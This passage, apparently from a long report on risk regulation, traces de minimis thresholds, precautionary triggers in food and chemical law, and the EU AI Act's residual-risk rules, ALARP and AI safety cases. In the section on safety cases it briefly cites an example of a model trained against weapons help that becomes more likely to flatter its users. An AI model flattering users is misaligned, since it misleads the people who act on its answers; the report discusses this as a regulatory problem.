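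In August 1996, Congress took pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause through the Food Quality Protection Act (Cross 1997, *The Consequences of Consensus*). The Act instead required "a reasonable certainty" that no harm would result from a person's combined exposure to a pesticide. The Delaney Clause still applies to other food additives and to dyes. In January 2025, the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for Red No. 3 in food, although the agency said that the mechanism by which the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

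### Letting a substance through without full testing

In 1995 the FDA adopted an easier way to apply a de minimis line. Its "threshold of regulation" covers substances that may seep into food from packaging or processing equipment, many of which have never been tested for cancer. A company can ask for an exemption if its substance would make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet, or 1.5 micrograms a day for someone who eats and drinks 3 kilograms a day.

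The FDA derived this figure from the potencies of known carcinogens. At that dose, an untested substance would probably pose a lifetime cancer risk below about one in a million, even if it later proved carcinogenic. The company still has to identify the substance, show how much reaches food and report what is already known about its toxicity, but it can skip the long feeding studies. The rule excludes known carcinogens and substances the FDA has reason to suspect are carcinogenic, so it does not conflict with the Delaney Clause.

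Some carcinogens would pose a risk above one in a million at 0.5 ppb. The hypothetical substance with a potency of 0.05 reached that risk at 0.4 ppb, so it would slightly exceed it at 0.5 ppb, and more potent carcinogens would exceed it by more. The FDA accepts a few such cases so that it doesn't have to require years of tests on every trace of glue or plastic.

The European Food Safety Authority uses a similar method, the "threshold of toxicological concern", but also considers a chemical's structure. If the structure suggests that an untested substance could damage DNA, the threshold is 0.0025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. That comes to 0.15 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult, a tenth of the FDA's figure. For most other substances, the thresholds range from 1.5 to 30 micrograms per kilogram a day. The authority excludes some especially potent groups, such as chemicals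 that resemble aflatoxin, and does not use the method where the law requires toxicity tests.

Both regulators screen chemicals using facts that are fairly easy to establish, mainly how much of a chemical people consume and its structure. This saves them work that the FDA could not avoid with the dyes.

### Many small risks added together

A one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer is small for each person but adds up across a country. If 300 million people bear it, about 300 would be expected to develop cancer from it over their lifetimes, or about four a year. A thousand such risks would cause about 300,000 cases and give each person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer, the figure Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. A small rate of harm would add up in the same way across hundreds of millions of AI users.

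Williams noted that a person would need exposure to more than 2,000 chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million risk, to reach even a hundredth of the danger of smoking. That is reassuring for an individual, but smoking is so dangerous that a hundredth of its risk is still a public health problem. Across 300 million people, 2,000 such chemicals would cause 600,000 cancers over a lifetime, or more than 8,000 a year.

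In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), the philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson pose a dilemma for the principle that regulators may ignore very small risks. Suppose 50 towns of 100,000 people each consider a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths in each town is 0.1, so each town may decide to ignore the risk. But across all 5 million people, the chance of at least one death is over 99%. Applying the principle town by town therefore means ignoring a nearly certain death. To apply it properly, a regulator would have to consider everyone affected, now and in the future, along with every other risk that people will add. No regulator can do that, so the principle loses its appeal as a shortcut.

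They also reject ignoring a risk because nobody could detect its effects. They borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, killing about five of every 1,000 people exposed. The first raises it from almost nothing to 0.5%, so investigators can identify the victims. The third raises it from 10% to 10.5%, so the extra deaths cannot be distinguished from ordinary variation.

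Another of their examples compares two playground paints that are identical except that one carries a tiny extra health risk. An analyst who ignores tiny risks must rank them as equal, although the safer one is plainly better. The philosopher Martin Smith has proposed ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than sufficiently improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory*, argue that this version does no better at ranking the paints.

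Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, were not persuaded. The practical defence is that regulators have limited time, and studying a harmless dye leaves them less of it for benzene. This is a good argument for the threshold of regulation, which avoids expensive tests, but a poor one for ignoring a risk that someone has already measured and could cheaply remove.

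The estimates also tend to be too high. The figure of 300 cases is based on the assumptions that everyone receives the full dose for life and that the straight-line relation between dose and risk seen at high doses also holds at low ones. The true number could be far lower, or zero. That defence depends on the cautious assumptions behind cancer estimates, so it does not apply to a harm whose rate comes from counting actual victims.

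Regulators can consider the total number of expected cases as well as each person's risk. If everyone in a country of 300 million used the two dyes as heavily as the scientists assumed, the red one would cause at most 33 cancers over a lifetime and the orange one about 0.02. A one-in-a-million limit on individual risk treats the dyes the same, but a limit on total cases would distinguish between them. Travis and Hattemer-Frey found that federal agencies had been stricter when more people were exposed. In 1988, for example, the EPA proposed no new controls on benzene leaks from equipment, which it estimated caused 0.3 cancers a year, but did propose them for coke by-product plants, which it estimated caused three a year.

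A regulator can keep a list of what it has exempted and lower the exemption threshold as the list grows, without the perfect forecast that Lundgren and Stefánsson demand. The 1996 pesticide law moved in this direction. It requires the EPA to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home, and to consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way.

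## 1976 to 2013: Precautionary triggers in chemical and food law

Precautionary triggers let a regulator act on a risk that may be serious but that nobody has yet measured or even proved to exist, whereas the de minimis doctrine lets it ignore a risk known to be tiny. American judges approved a precautionary trigger in 1976, in a dispute about leaded petrol, and the European Union wrote a more general one into its food law in 2002.

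### Lead in petrol

Manufacturers had added lead to petrol since 1923 because it made engines more efficient. By the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Everyone agreed that enough lead in the blood is poisonous, but it was much harder to show that exhaust was poisoning anyone, because people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flaking lead paint. Everyone breathed the same polluted air, so scientists had no comparison group. Traffic had emitted lead at that rate for only 15 to 20 years, and the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear.

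The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency found "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Additive manufacturers sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for them two to one, but the full court reversed that decision five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

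Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that danger depends on both probability and severity, so either "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or "a greater risk of a lesser harm" can justify action. The F/(F + M) rule follows the same logic. Wright cited a recent case in which another appeals court had ordered a mining company to stop, within a reasonable time, dumping asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. The court had done so although it was still unproved that swallowing the fibres caused cancer.

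Wright allowed the EPA to rely on trends, suspected links and projections from imperfect data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". The Supreme Court set a stricter standard for workplace chemicals four years later, when Justice Stevens required proof that a significant risk was "more likely than not".

The manufacturers also argued that the EPA could regulate exhaust lead only if it was dangerous by itself. Wright replied with the example of a person who gets 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from air and another 30 from food. Neither source is dangerous alone, but together they can make the person ill. On the manufacturers' reading, regulators could hardly ever act, because almost every polluter could blame other sources. The EPA could therefore consider total exposure and cut the source that was easiest to control. The same reasoning would apply to any harm that builds up from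 many small contributions.

Other parts of the Clean Air Act had stricter triggers. The EPA had to find an actual adverse effect before it could list a pollutant for national air-quality standards. Wright thought this reasonable because a listing forced every state to clean up on a fixed timetable, with health taking priority over cost.

Before banning an additive, the EPA also had to find that emissions from the likely replacement would be less dangerous. The lead rule reduced lead rather than banning it, so this check did not strictly apply. It might not have helped much anyway, because a check on emissions could easily miss leaks from storage tanks. The industry's favourite replacement, MTBE, reduced smog, but McGarity's *MTBE* describes how the additive had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks by the end of the 1990s and polluted groundwater.

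### Lower triggers for testing and reporting

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in the same year as the *Ethyl* ruling. The act let the EPA order a manufacturer to test a chemical that "may present an unreasonable risk" if existing data were insufficient to judge the risk. The trigger for restricting a chemical was higher, because the agency needed a reasonable basis for concluding that the chemical "presents or will present" such a risk.

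Companies also had to tell the EPA immediately if they obtained information that reasonably supported the conclusion that one of their chemicals posed a "substantial risk". This duty applied even without proof of injury, but it did not require companies to look for evidence, so a company that never ran a study had nothing to report.

The testing trigger had a similar weakness, because the EPA needed some evidence of a possible risk before it could demand tests, and such evidence often doesn't exist for an untested chemical. The trigger for restrictions was even harder to meet. In 1991 an appeals court overturned most of the agency's ban on asbestos, partly because the EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate option.

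Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) argues that regulators replaced precaution and "endangerment" with formal risk assessment, and that this shift is to blame for the toxic chemicals now found in people's bodies worldwide. The asbestos case supports part of that argument, since the evidence against asbestos was about as strong as such evidence gets.

### From German law to the General Food Law

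West Germany's air pollution law of 1974 required the operators of industrial plants to take precautions (*Vorsorge*) against harmful effects, as well as to prevent known dangers. Governments adopted a version of this idea in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This principle does not specify how much evidence should lead a government to act, and it does not cover damage that is neither serious nor irreversible.

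The European Union made precaution a basis of its environmental policy in a treaty signed the same year, but did not define it. Governments then invoked the principle to keep out food from other member states. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU adopted a uniform rule for this reason.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out when officials could use it. The evidence had to be insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain, and a preliminary scientific evaluation had to show "reasonable grounds for concern". Two years later, Article 7 of the *General Food Law* turned this into a legal sequence:

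1. Officials assess the available information and identify a possible harm to health.
2. Scientific uncertainty remains after that assessment.
3. Officials may then take provisional measures while they wait for better evidence.
4. The measures must be proportionate, and must restrict trade no more than the chosen level of health protection requires.
5. Officials must review the measures within a reasonable time.

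Article 7 covers any "harmful effects on health", so it can apply to intermediate harms that the Rio wording would exclude. But it only permits action, so a government that sees the warning and does nothing has not broken it.

The Commission called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an entirely political responsibility". It accepted that the right response might be a research project, a recommendation or nothing at all. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, officials may require a producer to prove its product is safe, but must decide this case by case.

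The European Commission wanted provisional measures to continue for as long as the data were inconclusive and the risk seemed too high to impose on society. A provisional ban could therefore last for decades if nobody does the missing research.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

The EU's courts considered how little evidence can justify a precautionary ban in a case about antibiotics that European farmers fed to healthy livestock to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, banned four of these drugs because doctors also used them, or close relatives of them, to treat people. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect humans, though nobody had proved that this was happening.

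Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to suspend the ban. The court's president refused in June 1999 because economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to an announcement by the Court of Justice of the European Union at the time. Pfizer lost the full case in September 2002.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the court did not require the authorities to have conclusive evidence of the risk's existence or severity. But they could not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk that rested on "mere conjecture".

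Denmark had supplied much of the evidence. Its veterinary laboratory warned that virginiamycin could make bacteria resistant to the streptogramin family of antibiotics, and that the resistance could reach people. A later Danish study on live rats added evidence of such a transfer. The court cited three studies that supported a link and noted that antibiotic resistance had appeared worldwide. The World Health Organization and other expert bodies had also recommended ending the use of such drugs in feed. The Council therefore had a plausible mechanism and some experimental support, but no estimate of how many patients would be harmed.

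The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where doctors did not yet use streptogramins, and wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. The court held that the Council could depart from this advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. That seems right, because the committee could judge the evidence but had no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

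Pfizer also argued that the harm would be limited because resistant infections affected only patients with weak immune systems and new drugs could treat them. The court replied that protecting those patients was a valid aim and that resistance was "virtually irreversible". A risk to a fairly small group was therefore enough to justify precautionary action.

American regulators had similar worries but acted far more slowly. In 1977 the FDA announced plans to withdraw approval for certain uses of antibiotics in livestock. More than thirty years later it was still in court over the matter, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Food and Drug Administration*. In its assessment of virginiamycin, the FDA (2005) found critical gaps in the data and decided to keep monitoring the research. The EU had already banned the drug despite much the same gaps.

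### How often are early warnings wrong?

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published two large collections of case studies to learn from past warnings. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), it asked experts on each hazard to date the first warnings, trace how people responded and describe the costs. A 750-page second volume followed in 2013, with 20 new cases and a chapter on leaded petrol.

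In every case in the first volume, warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. The editors had invited industry to submit examples of false alarms but received no suitable ones. The cases show that delay can be very harmful. They cannot show how reliable early warnings are, because the editors started with known harms and looked backwards. If 20 disasters each had an early warning, the total number of warnings could still be 20 or 2,000.

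In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap. They searched for cases that someone had called a false alarm and found 88. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
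|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent precaution.

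The 88 cases cannot support so broad a claim. Most came from a small number of authors, several of them well-known critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner accepted four of these 88 complaints, but the share of all precautionary rules that proved unnecessary could be higher or lower. Critics presumably chose the cases that looked worst for regulators, which would make false alarms look too common. But their complaints would also have left out unnecessary rules that nobody complained about.

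The verdicts also depend heavily on the 32 disputed cases. If regulators had acted in a quarter of them and those risks later proved unreal, the number of false alarms would triple. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study labelled many uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating deliberately cautious estimates as true values. The 28 risks the study counts as real include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the FDA classes as generally safe.

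Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but argue that mistaken rules do less damage than missed hazards because regulators can catch the mistakes quickly. Two of their own examples suggest that correction can be slow. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiation of spices until 1983. Saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 until Congress removed the requirement in 2000.

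A better method would start with a set of warnings and follow them forward. Mazur came closer to this when he judged 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He looked for features visible at the outset that separated the true warnings from the false ones, such as who first raised the alarm and what biases they had. A regulator could use such features in a trigger, whereas a collection of disasters mostly shows that some trigger was needed.

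### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that precaution, taken literally, would paralyse regulators. Banning a product and allowing it can each create risks, so a rule against taking uncertain risks would forbid both.

The swine flu case shows what he meant. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the virus behind the pandemic of 1918–1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic followed, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated.

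One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. In hindsight, that was the better plan. But officials had good reason to fear delay, because the 1957 flu pandemic had arrived before most of the vaccine reached anyone.

The OECD's *The PP and innovation* sets out several replies to Sunstein. One, from a 2016 article by Kaebnick and colleagues, is that the charge against precaution "depends both on the triggers and the precautionary recommendations". European law requires officials to have scientific evidence of a particular harm before taking precautions, not to avoid every conceivable risk. The Commission's guidelines also require them to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Most imaginable dangers never meet the evidence trigger, so officials can still make a choice.

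This answers the literal version of Sunstein's objection but not a narrower one, which is that a trigger can identify a suspicious product without showing whether the remedy is any safer. MTBE is one example. The OECD gives another from energy policy, where rejecting one low-carbon source often means using a higher-carbon one. Regulators therefore need to examine the remedy as sceptically as the product.

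The OECD also recommends that regulators focus on how people may use a technology, through small trials and regular reviews, instead of simply allowing or banning it. American regulators did something similar with bacon in the late 1970s. Scientists had found that nitrites, which manufacturers use to cure meat, can form carcinogens called nitrosamines in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal, and no other preservative served all the same purposes. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound to block the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that nearly all bacon had no confirmable levels of nitrosamines within a year after monitoring began.

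## 2021 onwards: The EU AI Act and how much remaining risk is acceptable

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on AI that borrowed from all these older doctrines. The EU adopted it in 2024 as the AI Act. It bans a few uses as a precaution and leaves most others alone because the risk seems small. For many uses in between, companies must reduce the risk until the remainder, called residual risk, is "acceptable". The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, and lawyers have argued about what the term means since the first draft.

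### Four categories of use

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Teichmann describes four categories in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. The table lists them with the dates when the duties for each category start.

| Category | Examples | What the Act requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; reading employees' emotions | Nobody may sell or use the system | 2 February 2025 (two newer bans: 2 December 2026) |
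| High-risk | Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring; safety parts of machinery | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, security | 2 December 2027 (AI in regulated products: 2 August 2028) |
| Transparency only | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 (marking of AI-generated content: 2 December 2026) |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; video games | Nothing, though voluntary codes exist | None |

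The high-risk duties for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Portuguese law firm VdA gives August 2028 as the new date for AI inside regulated products. The transparency duties still started in August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the amendments also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

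In December 2026, therefore, the strictest and the lightest duties apply, but the high-risk duties, which cover many intermediate harms, do not yet apply. If a hiring tool screens out older applicants, the employer may face a claim under discrimination law, but the AI Act does not require the tool's developer to look for the problem until the end of 2027. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, including a compute threshold and a requirement to report serious incidents.

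### Triggers that do not need a catastrophe

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, policing, migration, and justice and elections. A system built for a listed use in one of these areas normally counts as high-risk from the day it goes on sale, before it has harmed anyone. Classifying systems this early suits harms that victims rarely notice, such as unfair rejections by a hiring tool, because a trigger that depended on complaints would hardly ever be met.

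Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only removes duplicate applications or polishes text that a person has written. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. The exemption works like a de minimis rule, except that developers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies and must document their reasons before they sell it. The Commission issued draft guidelines on the classification around the time of the July amendments, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

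Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within the eight areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission has to consider how many people a system could harm, how severe and reversible the harm would be, and the system's benefits. A companion chatbot that harms lonely teenagers does not obviously belong in any of the eight areas, so making it high-risk would probably take a new law.

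The main duty is in Article 9, which requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them "as far as technically feasible" through design. The developer must then control the risks it cannot remove and warn the system's users about them. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The developer makes that judgment, and usually no outsider checks it before the system goes on sale.

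National authorities can also act after release. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to investigate. It must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. Under Article 82, it must also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This duty is stronger than the precautionary power in European food law, which is optional. Until December 2027, though, an authority that examines a hiring tool has no high-risk requirements to enforce.

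A fixed list is weak because it categorizes a system more by its area of use than by its danger. A harmless recruitment tool may need paperwork to avoid the high-risk rules, while a wellness app that gives bad health advice can avoid them because it does not count as a medical device. When the Commission proposed the Act, it conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it did not explain how it had chosen the areas. Legislators later added more uses with little justification.

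Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, would judge systems by realistic scenarios instead. They borrow a method from climate science, in which risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and how others respond. An exam-marking system might then be high-risk when it decides university places but not when it marks weekly homework. This approach would be more accurate, but every company could argue that its own scenario was harmless, much as companies exempted themselves from New York's earlier AI rule. A list that includes some harmless tools is probably worth accepting, provided that the exemption is quick to claim and someone checks the claims.

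### The dispute over "as far as possible"

The Commission's 2021 draft required developers to reduce risk "as far as possible" and did not mention cost. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) called this unworkable, because a developer can always add one more safeguard and needs to know when to stop.

Their evidence came from medical devices, for which European law already used the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as equivalent to ALARP, three years after losing its court case against Britain's version of that test. The standards body then ruled out any "room for economic considerations". Organisations that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to keep analysing costs, but in a separate document,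 so the rule evidently led companies to hide how they weighed money against safety without stopping them from doing it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which developers would have to "reasonably" judge the residual risk acceptable. In negligence cases, common-law courts ask how likely and how severe the harm was, what a precaution would have cost, and how much it would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent most road deaths but make driving far less useful. As a compromise, Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested the standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

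The final text includes Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but not "reasonably", and it follows the member governments' draft in limiting the duty to risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Teichmann concludes that cost counts, and reads ALARP's gross disproportion test into Article 9, partly because the article calls for "an appropriate balance" between measures. The wording gives this only modest support, because "technically feasible" sounds closer to "physically possible", the stricter test that the court rejected in the 1949 coal mine case. Still, Teichmann's reading is more workable, and developers will probably adopt it unless a court rules against it.

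The committees that write technical standards will have a large say in how much error or bias is acceptable, because the Act presumes that a company has complied if it follows an approved standard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that these committees had the right expertise or legitimacy, because their members are mostly industry insiders with little experience of human rights, and civil society groups often lack the money to take part. Copying the leading companies would be no safer. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, so as not to fall behind OpenAI.

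Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted affected groups to have a say and a public AI Office to issue guidance. The EU has since created the office, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded its role in enforcement. But Parliament's requirement to involve outside experts and stakeholders, where relevant, remains only in the Act's preamble. The Act also has no figures for tolerable levels of bias or loss of privacy like those Britain's regulator published for nuclear risk.

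### Do the British bands fit?

Novelli and colleagues and Teichmann both match the Act's categories to the three British bands of risk. They place prohibited uses in the unacceptable band, high-risk uses in the tolerable band, and minimal-risk uses in the broadly acceptable band. Novelli and colleagues also read "as far as possible" in the draft Act as a reference to ALARP, a reading the Commission had rejected for medical devices.

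Novelli and colleagues put chatbots and deepfakes in the tolerable band, while Teichmann treats them as broadly acceptable. If they are merely tolerable, ALARP would require every reasonably practicable precaution. But the Act's transparency category requires only a notice or a label, which does little for a distressed user who already knows that the chatbot is a machine.

The comparison also fails for small risks. A British employer must take cheap precautions even in the lowest band, but the Act does not require the developer of a minimal-risk system to make a fix that would cost almost nothing. The British bands depend on estimated death rates, so a hazard can change bands when new evidence emerges. Under the Act, a use stays in its category until the Commission or the legislators move it.

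### When to wait and monitor

The Lancaster University economist Kim Kaivanto combined precaution, de minimis and the cost of mistakes in a single model. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, gives a regulator three options: a red light (intervene now), a green light (allow the product now) or an amber light (wait and monitor). The choice depends largely on an expected cost ratio:

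R = [(1 − p) × F] / [p × M]

R is the expected loss from a false alarm divided by the expected loss from a miss, with p, F and M as before. If R is below 1, intervening has the lower expected loss, which is equivalent to the earlier rule p > F / (F + M).

Kaivanto also accounts for the quality of the evidence, measured by d′, which is the gap between the average test results for harmful and harmless products, divided by the usual spread of results. A test with a d′ of 0 is no better than tossing a coin. If R is very low, almost any test result would still justify intervening, so there is no point in waiting for one. If R is very high, almost no result would justify intervening. Between those extremes, the result could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor. Pauker and Kassirer used two thresholds in a similar way to advise doctors on when to run a test.

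The table applies Kaivanto's formula. It gives a red or green light when at least 99% of possible results would lead to the same decision, whether or not the product is harmful.

| Quality of evidence (d′) | Red light | Amber light | Green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | R below 1 | Never | R above 1 |
| 0.2 | R below 0.62 | 0.62 to 1.6 | R above 1.6 |
| 1 | R below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17 | R above 17 |
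| 2 | R below 0.0013 | 0.0013 to 775 | R above 775 |

The amber zone is narrowest when the evidence is poor. Waiting helps only if the next study can distinguish harmful products from harmless ones, so knowing little is not in itself a reason for a regulator to wait, though companies often argue that it is. Suppose a tutoring chatbot has a 20% chance of damaging pupils' learning, and a miss would be eight times as bad as a false alarm. R is then 0.5. If the available studies have a d′ of 0.2, the regulator should intervene now. If they have a d′ of 1, it should wait for the results, as long as little harm occurs in the meantime.

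In the model, the probability below which a regulator may ignore a risk depends on the evidence and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With a d′ of 1, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should intervene immediately only if the probability of harm is above about 65%. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the cut-off for immediate intervention falls to about 1.7%.

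Kaivanto uses the amber zone to justify regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under supervision on a limited scale, usually for about six months. These limits keep the harm from a miss low enough to avoid a red light, and the trial produces better evidence. Britain's medicines regulator launched a sandbox in May 2024 for AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with others, but VdA reports that the 2026 amendments delayed the deadline by a year, to August 2027.

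Small trials are much better at finding common harms than rare ones. A trial with 500 users will almost certainly reveal a harm that affects one user in 100, but has only about a 5% chance of revealing one that affects one in 10,000. Kaivanto also thinks this case for sandboxes fails for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses or estimate the cost of every mistake. Even for narrower products, interest groups would contest the numbers. This is a real difficulty, but a regulator who publishes F and M at least gives critics something specific to challenge.

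### Can a developer work out what is ALARP?

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, tried the calculation on a real engineering task. The team, which included staff from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, trained an AI model to find faults in radiographs of welds and tested it on 246 images. The model wrongly classified 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous welds as sound.

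The team compared three methods: a human inspector at £350 an image, the model alone, and a hybrid in which a human checked any weld that the model thought had one of the two more serious faults. For a sound weld, the hybrid cost £44 on average, compared with £350 for the inspector. For a cracked weld, the hybrid cost £3,441, compared with £1,350 for the inspector and repair, mainly because a missed crack could cause an expensive failure. If the three types of fault were equally common, the hybrid was the better choice only when more than about 84.5% of the welds were sound.

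The model caught all 60 welds with the third fault, in which the metal had not fully filled the joint. But 60 correct answers cannot prove that a model never fails, so the team's method still allowed for about a 1 in 64 chance that the model would pass such a weld as sound. An average failure would cost nearly £100,000, so this added about £1,500 to the expected cost of each such weld.

For 100 such welds, Di Francesco and colleagues calculated that more testing of the model would be worth up to £5,107. They considered the risk ALARP once further testing would cost more than it was worth. Britain's gross disproportion test requires more spending than that, and a factor of 3 would raise the limit to about £15,000.

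The calculation was possible because the model had one task and four possible answers, and the team could put a price on each mistake. It assumed that human inspectors never made mistakes, which biased the calculation against the model. Even a good calculation can go out of date, because error rates may change when the welds, the equipment or the model changes.

A general-purpose chatbot can give endless different answers, and few of its mistakes cause a known amount of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how AI researchers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced them in 1965. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from industries such as nuclear power to work poorly for the most capable AI models.

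They also found no established industry standards from which AI developers could derive safety requirements. This gap is serious because most British ALARP decisions rely on good practice rather than calculations. Good practice takes time to develop, and AI companies release new models every few months. Teichmann argues that the Act can cope with fast change because it refers to the "state of the art", so developers must remove more risk as techniques improve. But if nobody has solved a problem yet, every developer can call the remaining risk acceptable.

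Extreme risks cause a different difficulty. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. They suggest that ALARP helps, because a company could stop adding precautions once the cost of more became grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so a company that applied this test literally could never stop. ALARP works much better for harms below catastrophe, where the possible loss is finite.

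AI safety cases often leave those harms out. Feakins and colleagues cite an influential definition that covers only thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. In their example of a smaller harm, a developer uses human feedback to train a model not to help with weapons, but the training also makes the model more likely to flatter its users. The developer, as the "risk owner", may accept this side effect, even though the users are the ones who may act on the flattery.

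Harms to rights are especially hard to price. The Health and Safety Executive had official values for deaths and injuries, but none for an unfair job rejection. Vargas and De Gregorio argue in *The Transformation of Risk Regulation* that EU digital law has moved from scientific measurement towards judgments about fundamental rights, partly because harms such as bias and loss of privacy are hard to measure. They also argue that the law leaves many of these judgments to companies. Averages can hide harms to rights too, since a hiring tool that makes few errors overall may make most of them about disabled applicants. A company generally cannot excuse illegal discrimination by showing that preventing it would be expensive.

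A regulator can still count harms that it cannot price. Britain's exposure limits for dangerous chemicals worked without an estimate of how many workers would fall ill. A European standard could similarly set a maximum gap in error rates between groups and require developers to narrow the gap further where they can. Developers would often need sensitive data to measure the gap, such as people's ethnicity or health, which privacy law restricts. Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which makes the gap somewhat easier to measure.

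## 2023 to 2026: Thresholds set at mass death and billion-dollar damage

The EU's high-risk rules depend on what people use an AI system for, so a hiring tool can meet the trigger without threatening anyone's life. That approach does not suit a general-purpose model, which has no single use. From 2023, governments and companies tried other triggers for these models, first computing power and then dangerous abilities. California and New York then passed laws defining the disasters they had in mind.

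### From computing power to dangerous abilities

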